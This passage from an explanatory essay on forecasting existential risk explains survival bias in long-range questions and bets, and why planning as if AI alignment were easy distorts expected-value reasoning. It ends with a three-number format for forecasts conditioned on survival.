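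Organisers can also ask people to predict what probability forecasters will give five years from now, and repeat the question every five years. This turns one distant question into a chain of questions that resolve sooner. However, each question leaves out the most urgent risk, which is extinction before it resolves. Suppose the risk is 10% by 2100, with 2 percentage points of that in the next five years. Survivors in five years would put the remaining risk at 8 ÷ 98, or 8.2%, so a perfect prediction of their estimate would be 8.2% instead of 10%.

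A bet can avoid the problem if the sceptic pays first. He might give a worried forecaster $100 now, which she repays with interest if people are still alive in 14 years. On an ordinary loan at 3% interest a year, she would repay $151. If she puts the chance of extinction by then at 10%, she should be willing to promise up to $168. The difference is so small that her decision may depend more on how much she needs the money than on what she believes.

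### Planning as if survival were certain

Some people reason that if alignment is extremely hard, everyone will die whatever they do, so they may as well assume it is easy. In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, warned against assuming something improbable because it is comforting, since a person who does this is no longer planning for the world they believe they live in.

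The habit is especially dangerous if people repeat it. Someone might assume that alignment is easy, that the leading companies will cooperate and that governments will act in time. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, a plan that relies on all three fits fewer than 3% of futures.

A plan can also do harm in the futures its makers ignore. Suppose building powerful AI quickly would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if alignment is easy but raise it by 3 points otherwise. If alignment has a 10% chance of being easy, a company that builds quickly raises the risk by 1.7 points in expectation (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10). Anyone who assumes that alignment is easy would count only the 10-point reduction and favor the plan.

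Giving more weight to futures where effort has more leverage is a different matter. A card player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as though it will be, because nothing she does will matter otherwise. But the futures with the most leverage are not necessarily the ones in which humanity is most likely to survive, as an invented example shows:

| Alignment is | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Share of surviving futures | Risk removed by one more project, in points | Share of the project's expected benefit |
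|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 5% | 57% | 0.01 | 6% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 82% |
| Extremely hard | 30% | 95% | 3% | 0.02 | 12% |

Someone who assumes survival will think mostly about the easy case, where humanity would probably survive without the project, even though the moderately hard case contributes the most benefit. Even the extremely hard case, which hardly appears among the surviving futures, contributes twice as much benefit as the easy one.

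Yudkowsky's warning and the card player's rule are compatible if people keep their real probabilities and count a plan's effects in every future. The card player can ignore the other cards only because she loses with all of them. Going fast makes catastrophe more likely in the futures where alignment is hard, so the company can't ignore those futures.

Assuming survival is reasonable when a decision doesn't affect the chance of survival and its outcome matters only if people survive. Choosing a pension fund is usually such a decision. A worker who thinks humanity has an 80% chance of lasting until she retires can compare funds as if survival were certain, since none of them will be any use to her otherwise. But when she decides whether to save the money or spend it now, she has to account for the 20% chance that humanity won't last.

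### How to state the forecast

A forecast that assumes survival should come with three numbers, which are the probability of survival, the forecast given survival and the forecast without that condition. A forecaster might write:

"Humanity has an 80% chance of reaching 2060 without an existential catastrophe. If it does, there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. If we don't assume survival, the chance that AGI arrives by 2060 is 58%."

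Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%, the chance that humanity survives and AGI arrives. The other 18 percentage points come from futures in which AGI arrives and an existential catastrophe happens by 2060. Catastrophe happens in 20% of all futures, so the forecaster must believe that AGI arrives in 90% of those. This suggests that she expects most of the danger to come from AGI, or at least to follow its arrival.

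Comparing the three numbers also reveals some mistakes. If the chance of survival is 80% and the chance of AGI given survival is 50%, the unconditional chance of AGI must be between 40% and 60%. Someone who gives 35% or 70% has made an error or changed the question halfway through.

She should also say which outcomes count as a catastrophe, and whether she dates one by the point of no return or by the last death. To say when AGI would arrive if no other catastrophe were possible, she needs a fourth number, which she can't calculate from the other three without further assumptions. Survivors in 2060 can check whether AGI has arrived, but that will test only the 50%.
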